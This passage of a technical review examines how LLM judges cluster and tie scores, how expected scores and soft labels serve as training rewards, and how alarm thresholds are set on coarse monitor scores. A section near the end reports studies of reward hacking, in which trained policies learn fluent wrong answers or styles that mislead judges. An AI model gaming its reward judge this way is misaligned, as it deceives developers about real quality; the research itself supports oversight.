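Apollo Research required every judge to write a detailed, structured justification with its score, even with thinking off, and suggests that this may have supplied most of the benefit of thinking. The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiments of Wang and colleagues, which compared reasoning with an immediate score. It suggests that a developer could switch off a strong judge's thinking to obtain log-probabilities without losing much, as long as the judge still writes a justification. Apollo Research included GPT-5.4 with thinking off in one of its recommended combinations, and users have obtained log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 in this setting.

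### Labels that came from models

Apollo Research used several models to produce its reference scores in stages of scoring, review and correction, with access to the details of the inserted failure. The study therefore measures agreement with this process, and a judge could score well by making the same mistakes. Apollo Research calls this circularity the most important caveat. Its staff adjusted the process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Because they stopped once the match was good, that figure probably overstates the agreement somewhat.

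The circularity could also favour combinations of models. A reference that blends several models' judgements may be closer to an average across companies than to any single judge, even where the single judge is right. If the reference is wrong about a run, every judge that scored the run correctly would also appear to be wrong in the same direction, which would raise the measured correlation between the judges' errors.

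The study is also limited because models inserted the failures. Only 45 of the 2,904 runs had a reference score of 10, so the study provides little evidence about the most severe cases. For a single judge, the correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between types of failure, and the absolute error varied by up to about 0.9 points. Deletions were usually the easiest to score and ignored instructions the hardest.

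Resampling leaves a judge's bias in place whatever the reference scores are, because this follows from the arithmetic of averaging. The reference scores do affect the size of each judge's bias, and therefore which combination of models is best. A developer can check how much resampling could help, without any labels, by scoring a few hundred items twice. If the two scores nearly always agree, further runs will add almost nothing, and the remaining errors can only come from bias.

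## Why written scores cluster and tie

A judge that gives an item the same score on every run can still give that score to hundreds of other items. Judges regularly use only a few of the 101 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, so a finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent these ties.

### Round numbers and crowded ends

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored summaries on a scale from 1 to 100. Most ratings fell between 70 and 100, and the models almost never gave scores from 1 to 60. The ratings also clustered on round numbers, with 90 and 95 far more common than 92. People favour round numbers too, and academic grading often leaves the lower part of a 100-point scale empty. Models may have learned both patterns from human writing, but Stureborg and colleagues leave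 the cause of the round-number pattern open.

Newer judges also cluster their scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated 2,284 of its own answers to mathematics, science, coding and general requests on a scale from 0 to 5, and gave 78.9% of them a 5. Two answers drawn at random would therefore tie at least 62% of the time (0.789²). Some of these ties are justified, because many of the answers were correct.

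The number of distinct scores a judge uses is a poor measure of how well it separates items. If a share $p_s$ of the items receives score $s$, two items drawn at random tie with probability $\sum_s p_s^2$. The inverse, $1/\sum_s p_s^2$, is the number of equally used scores that would produce the same tie rate. Suppose a judge gives 85 to half of the items, 90 to 30%, and each of 20 other scores to 1%. The sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.002 = 0.342, so this judge uses 22 distinct scores but produces ties about as often as a judge that uses three scores equally.

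### What happens when the scale changes

Kim and colleagues tried 13 scales with the same responses, criteria and judge, and converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0 to 5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

The largest shifts came from scales with unusual endpoints, on which the judge still favoured certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0 (58.5% of the time), not the maximum of 7.2. A 7.0 lies 80% of the way up that scale, so it converted to 80, whereas the judge's usual 5 out of 5 converted to 100. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often wrote 2.0, which lies 95% of the way up, and far fewer scores shifted.

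Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent response reduced the problem. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, the share of mathematics scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. The instruction makes scores more comparable between scales but doesn't prevent ties. With it, 95.4% of the mathematics answers received the maximum, so at least 91% of pairs tied.

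Studies also differ on which scale is best. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six judges with 12 human raters on 150 items. The two groups' average scores matched best on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on one from 0 to 10. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked summaries most like humans did on a scale from 1 to 10. The first study compared scores and the second compared rankings, and a judge can rank items correctly while scoring them all too high. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so their result concerns the range of the numbers, not how many different scores the judge could use.

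### Measures that allow for ties

The tie rate is the share of pairs in which both items receive the same score. It should appear next to any measure of accuracy, because some measures ignore tied pairs and others give them half a point.

Kendall's τ-b is a rank correlation that adjusts for ties. Out of $N$ pairs, let $C$ be the number that the judge and the reference put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. If $T_S$ pairs tie in the judge's scores and $T_O$ pairs tie in the reference scores, then

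$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_S)(N - T_O)}}$

Suppose that the reference orders every pair. Out of every 100 pairs, the judge orders 30 correctly and 10 wrongly, and ties the other 60. The table shows how three measures change when something breaks those ties:

| | As written | Ties broken at random | Ties broken 55% correctly | Ties broken 70% correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on untied pairs | 75% | 60% | 63% | 72% |
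| Agreement, ties earn half | 60% | 60% | 63% | 72% |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Agreement on untied pairs makes the original judge look best because it leaves out the 60 pairs the judge tied. Breaking those ties at random lowers Kendall's τ-b, although it loses no information. In this example, τ-b rises only if the new scores order about 60% or more of the tied pairs correctly. An expected score that orders 55% of them correctly improves decisions slightly but has a lower τ-b than the written score.

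Ties may affect comparisons between single and averaged ratings. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten GPT-4 ratings raised Kendall's τ from 0.339 to 0.397 on a 1-to-5 scale but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on a 1-to-10 scale. They suggest that the higher temperature used for the averaged ratings caused the drop. If their version of τ adjusts for ties, the drop could also be partly because averaging leaves fewer ties.

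### Choosing the best of four responses

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied how ties affect best-of-n selection, which generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The study used 5,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses from Llama models, two of them from the same model with the same instructions. Landesberg reports that the judge, GPT-5 at temperature 0, wrote a whole number from 0 to 100 without an explanation. The dataset supplied a reference score for each response.

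The judge used only about 20 distinct values. It tied 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied 16.1%. Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which might look good enough for choosing responses. Landesberg measured the quality of the choices by the share of the possible gain that they captured:

$\text{captured gain} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$

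Each term is an average reference score. The judge captured only 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best response for 31.6% of the prompts.

The correlation is misleading because the judge and the reference can agree that some prompts get poor responses from every model without agreeing on which of the four responses to a prompt is best. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27.

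A simple model shows how much the judge could have captured with this weaker correlation and no ties. Suppose that quality $O$ and judge score $S$ both follow a standard normal distribution, with

$S = \rho\, O + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$

where $Z$ is independent noise. The expected quality of a response with score $S$ is $\rho S$. The highest of four judge scores is on average as high as the highest of four quality values, so the chosen response captures a share $\rho$ of the possible gain. With $\rho$ = 0.27, that is 27%, only 6 points more than the measured 21.0%. The weak correlation therefore seems to matter more than the ties. But the judge's coarse scores may have lowered the correlation itself, so 6 points could understate the effect of ties.

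A scale of 20 levels would do little harm if the judge used them evenly, since unrelated responses would tie 5% of the time. In a simulation by Landesberg with a fixed amount of noise, the captured gain was 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 levels and 40.8% for five.

Landesberg also rounded the judge's scores to a 20-level scale on 3,741 of the prompts. The tie rate rose from 65.1% to 65.2%, and the captured gain stayed at 20.7%. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring does not fully explain the poor choices. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the judge already used only about 20 values, so rounding removed almost no detail. It also can't show what finer scores would have achieved.

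Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama gave tied scores about equally often, but Claude captured more than twice as much of the gain because it was right more often on untied pairs. GPT-5.2 and Claude had similar agreement on untied pairs, so GPT-5.2's much lower tie rate probably explains most of its lead.

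It is unclear which models produced the later study's main results. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same set of prompts and responses. Its reference scores came from GPT-5 at temperature 1, because temperature 0 was not available, and its judge was the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano at temperature 0. If the later study reused those scores, its reference scores did not come from humans, and its judge may have been GPT-4.1-nano. That would also explain why GPT-5 captured 79.8% of the gain in the later study's separate 40-prompt test, since it would have been predicting its own earlier scores. This is an inference from the two descriptions. The high tie rate doesn't depend on the reference scores, but it may come from a much weaker judge than GPT-5.

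### Comparing responses directly

Landesberg next tested whether the judge could tell tied responses apart when it saw both of them in one prompt. The prompt allowed a tie only if the responses were truly indistinguishable. These are the results on 7,000 pairs:

| | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Agreement, ties earn half | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
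| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. Direct comparison gave an answer for 97.9% of them and was 78.5% accurate. Accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. A judge could therefore find a difference in most of these tied pairs. However, if GPT-4.1-nano wrote the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, part of the improvement came from using a stronger judge.

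Comparisons did not always keep their advantage with four responses, which take six comparisons instead of four separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, on 100 prompts, the captured gain was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. With GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens in both tests. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, at 51.3% against 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. A developer would need to test both methods with the number of responses the program will choose from.

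### Asking for a probability instead

A judge can also write down the probability that one response is better than another. Landesberg compared these written probabilities with log-probabilities on 490 pairs. The judge gave the written probabilities by answering the question "What is the probability that Response A is better than Response B?" Landesberg took the log-probabilities from the tokens "A" and "B" when the judge had to choose.

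Landesberg sorted each set of probabilities into five equal ranges and compared the average probability in each range with how often A was better. The average difference, or calibration error, was 0.12 for elicited probabilities and 0.27 for log-probabilities. In the top range, log-probabilities averaged 98%, but A was better only 61% of the time. Elicited probabilities averaged 88% in that range, and A was better 76% of the time.

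The calculation gives all five ranges equal weight, but most of the log-probabilities fell into the lowest and highest ranges, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37. So a typical log-probability in this test was probably off by more than 0.27. Preference tuning would be expected to push log-probabilities to these extremes.

The test covers choices between two responses, so it doesn't show that a written score is better calibrated than an expected score on a numeric scale. If the original GPT-5 returns no log-probabilities, as users report, the test can't have used that model for both methods. An elicited probability is also a written number, so judges are likely to overuse round values such as 70% and 80%, which would bring back ties.

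### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge may give two responses the same score and then prefer one of them in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts this as a conflict. It also counts cases where the judge scores one response higher but then prefers the other or declares a tie. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote scores from 1 to 5, 23.32% of pairs had a conflict.

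The TrustJudge method has the judge score on a 100-point scale, computes the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. This reduced conflicts to 14.89% for Llama and from 27.95% to 22.60% for GPT-4o. A G-Eval-style probability-weighted sum of scores already reduced them to 15.77% and 23.18%, so TrustJudge's further changes added little.

(The printed formula for TrustJudge applies a softmax to the probabilities themselves. Taken literally, this would move every score towards the middle of the scale, and a judge certain of a 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 would get about 3.5. Applied to log-probabilities, the same formula gives the ordinary expected score, which is presumably what the researchers intended.)

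A fall in conflicts doesn't by itself show that the expected score recovered information. Breaking ties by coin toss would remove about half of the conflicts in which the written scores tied but the comparison had a winner. If such ties made up at least 16.9 of Llama's 23.3 percentage points, coin tosses would have reduced its conflicts as much as TrustJudge did. A more direct measure is how often each method came closer to the human-checked score. For Llama, TrustJudge came closer than the written score in 51.8% of cases on the 5-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale, a small advantage.

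*TrustJudge* also addresses contradictions among comparisons, such as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders, added the probabilities for each outcome (win, tie or loss) across the two orders, and chose the outcome with the highest total. With Llama, this reduced the measured rate of contradictions in sets of five responses from 15.22% to 4.40%.

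### Rounding, or no difference to find

Ties between written scores have two causes, and an expected score can help with only one of them. In the following invented example, a judge rates three responses on a scale from 0 to 100 and uses only multiples of 5:

| | 80 | 85 | 90 | Greedy rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 80 | 82.5 |
| Response Y | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 80 | 81.0 |
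| Response Z | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 80 | 81.0 |

X and Y tie because of rounding, like responses A and B in the first section. The expected score recovers the difference even though the judge assigns almost no probability to 82 or 83.

Y and Z tie because the judge gives them identical score distributions. If people prefer Y, nothing computed from those distributions can show it. Rescaling the scores can't help either, because equal scores stay equal under any conversion. Landesberg confirmed this with order-preserving calibration methods, which changed the captured gain by only −0.3 percentage points on average.

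Two score distributions are rarely exactly the same, so an expected score will break nearly every tie, whatever caused it. Having fewer ties therefore doesn't show that the scores have improved. When Landesberg averaged five ratings per response on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for the highest score fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adding response length to the calibration also broke ties. It raised the captured gain by 2.6 points on average but reduced agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points.

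A developer can tell the two causes apart with labelled data:

1. Collect pairs that tie in the written scores but have a known preferred item.
2. Compute both expected scores, and count how often the preferred item has the higher one. Any remaining exact ties count as half.
3. Compare the result with 50%.

A result clearly above 50% means that rounding hid useful information. With 400 independent pairs, chance alone would usually give between 45% and 55%. Pairs that share a prompt or an item are not independent, so the margin should come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg did for the main results. In the MT-Bench experiment described earlier, the expected scores of both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave results clearly above 50% on tied pairs.

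A result near 50% means that the expected score adds nothing on these pairs. If the program reads the right tokens, the developer should next have the judge compare the same pairs directly. If the judge succeeds, it can distinguish the texts when given both, and the developer should change the prompt or the format. If it fails, the developer needs a better judge or human reviewers. A result clearly below 50% suggests that the leftover probability follows something the reference doesn't reward, such as length.

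For a monitor, each pair should contain one harmful and one harmless item from the same tie block. The expected score's AUROC on these tied pairs is then the share it orders correctly, $a$. If a share $t$ of all harmful–harmless pairs tie, and the other pairs keep their order, the overall AUROC changes by $t\,(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$, the same formula as for accuracy on pairs of responses. With 40% of pairs tied and 70% of those ordered correctly, AUROC rises by 0.08.

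The labelled items should be as hard to tell apart as the ones the judge will score in use. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main benchmark, the correlation with the reference rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the original four responses apart.

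## Judge scores as rewards and training labels

Flaws in a scoring method, such as ties between responses, have wider effects in training than when one person is choosing between two drafts. In training, a judge may score hundreds of thousands of responses, and the developer adjusts a model to fit those scores, so the model learns the method's distortions. The scores can serve as labels for a separate reward model, which then supplies the rewards, or they can be used directly as rewards during reinforcement learning.

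### Hard and soft labels

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives response A a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ of being better than response B, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards. If the label $q$ is the judge's answer to whether A is better, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy:

$L = -\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$

A hard label is 0 or 1, and a soft label is the judge's probability. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability 0.55. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at $p$ = 0.55, or a reward difference of $d$ = 0.20. If the developer rounds the label to 1, the loss becomes $-\log p$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows, so training on this pair pushes the two rewards apart without limit.

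The slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $p - q$. For a reward model that starts undecided, at $p$ = 0.5, this gives:

| Judge's probability | Initial push, soft label | Initial push, hard label | Best $d$, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 4.60 |

Rounding makes the near-tie's effect on the reward model ten times as strong and gives it the same label as a near-certain preference. Drawing each label at random according to the judge's probabilities would avoid this. Among 100 similar pairs, about 55 labels would favour A and 45 would favour B, instead of all 100 favouring A as they do with rounding, and the fitted probability would again be about 0.55.

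Soft labels are better than hard labels only if the judge's probabilities are roughly right. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI labelling as replacing the probability that people prefer A with a model's estimate of it. If people preferred A in 95% of the pairs where a judge gives A a probability of 0.55, a hard label of 1 would be closer to the true rate than the soft label of 0.55.

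### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harm. A feedback model compared 182,831 pairs of responses, each time applying one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers normalised the probabilities of the feedback model's two possible answers and used them as labels to train a reward model.

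"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, but this was a qualitative judgement without published measurements. The paper suggests that soft labels may have worked because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. That model had not been preference-tuned, so the finding may not apply to a judge whose probabilities have been sharpened by such tuning.

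When the feedback model reasoned first, its text usually said which response was better, and the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped them, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly, and 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Under the narrower range, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.6, and the best reward difference falls from 4.60 to 0.41. Most of the original values were extreme, so most labels became 0.4 or 0.6, which preserve the judge's preference but almost nothing about its strength.

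Lee, Phatale and colleagues (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023) also trained reward models on soft labels, averaged over both orders of presentation. They chose soft labels because these carry more information, but their main text reports no comparison with hard labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model, a method they call direct RLAIF. A judge rates each response from 1 to 10, and the reward is its expected score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the same small judge in both versions, people preferred the direct version's summaries 60% of the time. They credit the improvement to avoiding a trained reward model, which makes errors and becomes outdated as the model in training changes, so the result doesn't show that expected scores work better than written ones.

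Later work uses both probability-weighted and sampled scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model with expected scores from 0 to 9 to obtain "a more discriminative reward signal". *Grad2Reward* (2026) instead samples one true/false verdict for each criterion in a rubric. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses soft rewards because a response can meet some requirements and miss others. *RLPR* (2025) derives its reward from the probability of generating a known reference answer, so it needs no judge.

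### Sampled and greedy ratings as rewards

The model in training is called the policy. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $r$ is the reward, many training methods follow the policy gradient, which Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, write as

$\nabla J = E\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\right]$

Each response contributes to the gradient the change that would make it more likely, multiplied by its reward. Because the reward is only a multiplier, replacing the expected score with a sampled rating makes individual updates noisier but leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

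Using the judge's most likely score (the greedy rating) as the reward changes what training optimises. Suppose the judge gives one response a 55% chance of a 6 and a 45% chance of a 10, and gives another a certain 7. The first has the higher expected score (7.8) and the higher average sampled score, but the second has the higher greedy rating, 7 rather than 6. With greedy ratings, an improvement also earns no extra reward until it changes the most likely score.

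*ReDit* (2025) addresses the training problems of discrete rewards by adding random noise to them (dithering). The noise breaks ties but contains no information about the responses. A sampled rating is also noisy, but a response with a better score distribution gets higher ratings more often.

A developer who can't read log-probabilities can reduce the noise by averaging $n$ ratings per response, or spend the same money on scoring more responses. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one rating, $s$ the standard deviation of the expected scores of different responses to a prompt, and $c_g$ and $c_j$ the costs of generating a response and of judging it once. If the size of $\nabla \log \pi$ is similar across responses, the best number of ratings is about

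$n = \frac{\sigma}{s}\sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_j}}$

With $\sigma$ = 0.86, $s$ = 0.20 and equal costs, that is about four ratings per response. If generating a response costs a tenth as much as judging it, one rating is enough, and the remaining money should go to new responses.

### Four responses under GRPO

The expected gradient stays the same only if the program doesn't divide rewards by their spread. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method, does divide by it. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each response, which takes the place of the reward in the gradient:

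$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$

Subtracting the mean is harmless, because the average of sampled ratings minus their mean equals the same difference in expected scores. Division by the standard deviation is what breaks the equality. Take responses A and B from the first section and add two more, C and D, all with a greedy rating of 7:

| Response | Greedy rating | Advantage | Expected score | Minus the mean | Advantage |
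|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7.55 | 0.29 | 1.45 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7.00 | −0.26 | −1.33 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 7.20 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 7.30 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

The greedy ratings are all the same, so the group contributes nothing to training. Groups with identical rewards can be common. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. An easy prompt contributed to an average of 5.26 training steps per run, while a prompt from a much harder set contributed to only 2.14.

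The expected scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and dividing by it turns small differences into large advantages. Scores of 7.0055, 7.0000, 7.0020 and 7.0030 would produce the same advantages. Differences that small can be numerical noise, like the changes Lin saw when re-running identical prompts.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge score that is constant within a GRPO group adds nothing to the ranking of the group's responses, and argues that a nearly constant score adds almost nothing. The paper combines the judge's score with a second reward for whether the answer succeeds when a program executes it, and this second reward normally supplies the variation within a group. If the judge's score is the only reward, or the second reward is the same for every response in the group, GRPO scales up the small differences in the judge's score, as in the table.

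The spread of sampled ratings also includes the judge's own noise. In a large group, the expected update for one prompt points in the same direction with either kind of score, but GRPO divides it by $s$ for expected scores and by $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$ for sampled ratings. With $s$ = 0.20 and $\sigma$ = 0.85, the update from sampled ratings is less than a quarter as large. When the responses differ more, with $s$ = 2 and the same $\sigma$, it is 92% as large. GRPO with expected scores therefore puts relatively more weight on prompts where the judge sees little difference between the responses. If that small difference is meaningless, it pushes the policy the same way every time it arises, whereas sampling noise averages out.

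*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division. The advantages in the example are then the values in the "Minus the mean" column, so a group with small differences has a small influence. The change was originally meant to remove a bias in pass/fail tasks, where the division gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division weights an improvement on a prompt by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy solves the prompt. This weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

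Some evidence suggests that dropping the division helps in practice, though it comes from a different task than learning from a judge's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.06 on its calibration measure for one 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who wants to keep the division could set a minimum for the standard deviation. With a minimum of 0.5, A's advantage would be about 0.6.

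### Verifiers that average over rationales

A generative verifier is a language model trained to check solutions by writing a verdict. The simplest version in *Generative Verifiers* (2024) answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the score for ranking candidate solutions. If a verifier writes a rationale first, a program can sample $K$ rationales and average the probabilities that follow them:

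$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{rationale}_k)$

Probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10 average to 0.68. A majority vote would return only "yes" and hide the problem described in one rationale.

Early results are mixed on whether averaging over several reasoning texts makes a judge more accurate. Bai and colleagues found that averaging over five texts improved accuracy slightly on 438 comparisons of responses. Lee and colleagues found that averaging made their judge agree less with people. They sampled the reasoning at a temperature above 0, which may have made the individual texts worse.

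### The few direct comparisons

Few published experiments train the same policy with the same judge on both continuous and discrete rewards. Su and colleagues ran one with yes/no verdicts. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, answered school mathematics questions and college-level exam questions from many subjects. A verifier saw the final step of each answer along with an expert's reference answer. The reward was either the verifier's sampled verdict (1 or 0) or the probability behind it. These are the policy's accuracies after training, in percent:

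| Training method and verifier | Maths, verdict | Maths, probability | Many subjects, verdict | Many subjects, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

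On mathematics, the two rewards performed about equally, with the probability reward 0.2 points behind on average. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier was nearly certain of these verdicts, which would make the two rewards almost identical. On the college questions, the probability reward did better in four of six settings, by 1.7 points on average. Su and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from variation between training runs.

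Part of the gain may also come from how the rewards were scaled. Su and colleagues divided rewards by their standard deviation across each batch, then subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Probabilities vary less than sampled verdicts, so this division enlarges them more and weakens the penalty relative to the reward.

Another weakness of the evaluation is that the model that graded the final answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was also the larger verifier in training and had supplied the labels for the smaller verifier. Its grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's in a separate check, but a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would still have looked more accurate than it was.

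The closest evidence for ratings on a longer scale comes from *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which does not train a policy and leaves reinforcement learning to future work. Ji and colleagues trained a small judge to rate proof steps from 1 to 5, with an extra loss on the squared error of its expected score. It ordered 84.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.5% for a judge trained without that loss and scored by the integers it wrote. Because the judges differ in both their training and how their scores were read, the gain can't be credited to the expected score alone.

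### When the policy exploits the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$

The judge's bias includes, for example, a preference for long answers. Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when training increases the average bias instead of the quality of the answers. Neither expected scores nor sampled ratings protect against this, because both retain the judge's bias.

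Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how far this can go with a continuous reward. Small Qwen2.5 policies solved school mathematics problems, and a judge that did not see the correct answers was asked whether each solution was right. The reward came from the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", which Wang converted to a calibrated probability using samples from the policies before training. Acceptance below is the share of held-out answers that scored above a fixed threshold:

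| Policy | Judge | Acceptance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations. When Wang rewarded the policies for correct answers instead, the larger one gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the problem for that policy. The smaller policy made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

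Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with one mistake. One was correct until the last step, where it added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31, and the strongest judge scored it 0.82. Calibration before training did not prevent this, because training changed the answers that the judges scored. Judges that initially separated right from wrong answers better were generally exploited less (the rank correlation between initial AUROC and final exploitation was −0.69). The policies and judges were small, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning.

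Liu and colleagues also used expected scores as rewards and found the same problem on general requests. They trained judges to imitate a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used that model to check the results. When the judges did not reason, the rewards they gave kept rising during training while the stronger model's scores began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger model, but largely by learning a style of output that misled it and other judges.

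Labels can lead to exploitation too. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on AI labels and found that too much training against it made their assistant overly harsh and prone to stock phrases of reassurance.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed kind of response and the judge rewards it. Under GRPO with greedy ratings, a trick that raises a response's expected score from 7.0 to 7.3 may bring no extra reward, because the written score stays at 7. With expected scores, the response gets a positive advantage whenever the rest of the group scores lower. Continuous rewards could therefore speed up exploitation as well as real improvement. Wang and Liu and colleagues don't report matching runs with discrete rewards, so their results don't show whether this happens. Testing it would require training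 the same policy on greedy, sampled and expected scores from one judge, then grading the results with labels produced without that judge.

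## Setting an alarm threshold on a coarse monitor score

In training, any difference between two rewards can affect the model. A monitor uses its score for one decision: it raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise does nothing. (In AI control research, which prepares for models that work against their developers, high-scoring outputs also go to human audit.)

Harmless outputs usually far outnumber harmful ones, so developers tend to start from the number of false alarms that users or reviewers can tolerate and look for the threshold that catches the most harm within that limit. If many outputs share a written score, every threshold may produce either far more or far fewer false alarms than the limit.

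### No cutoff between 80 and 90

Suppose that a monitor scores 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful outputs for harm, from 0 to 100, and writes only multiples of 10. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Harmless outputs | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 210 | 40 |
| 70 or less | 9,750 | 30 |

The developer can accept a false positive rate of 1%, which is 100 false alarms. A cutoff at 90 produces 40 false alarms (0.4%) but catches only 30% of the harmful outputs. A cutoff at 80 catches 70% but produces 250 false alarms (2.5%). A cutoff at 85 flags the same outputs as one at 90, because no output scores between 80 and 90.

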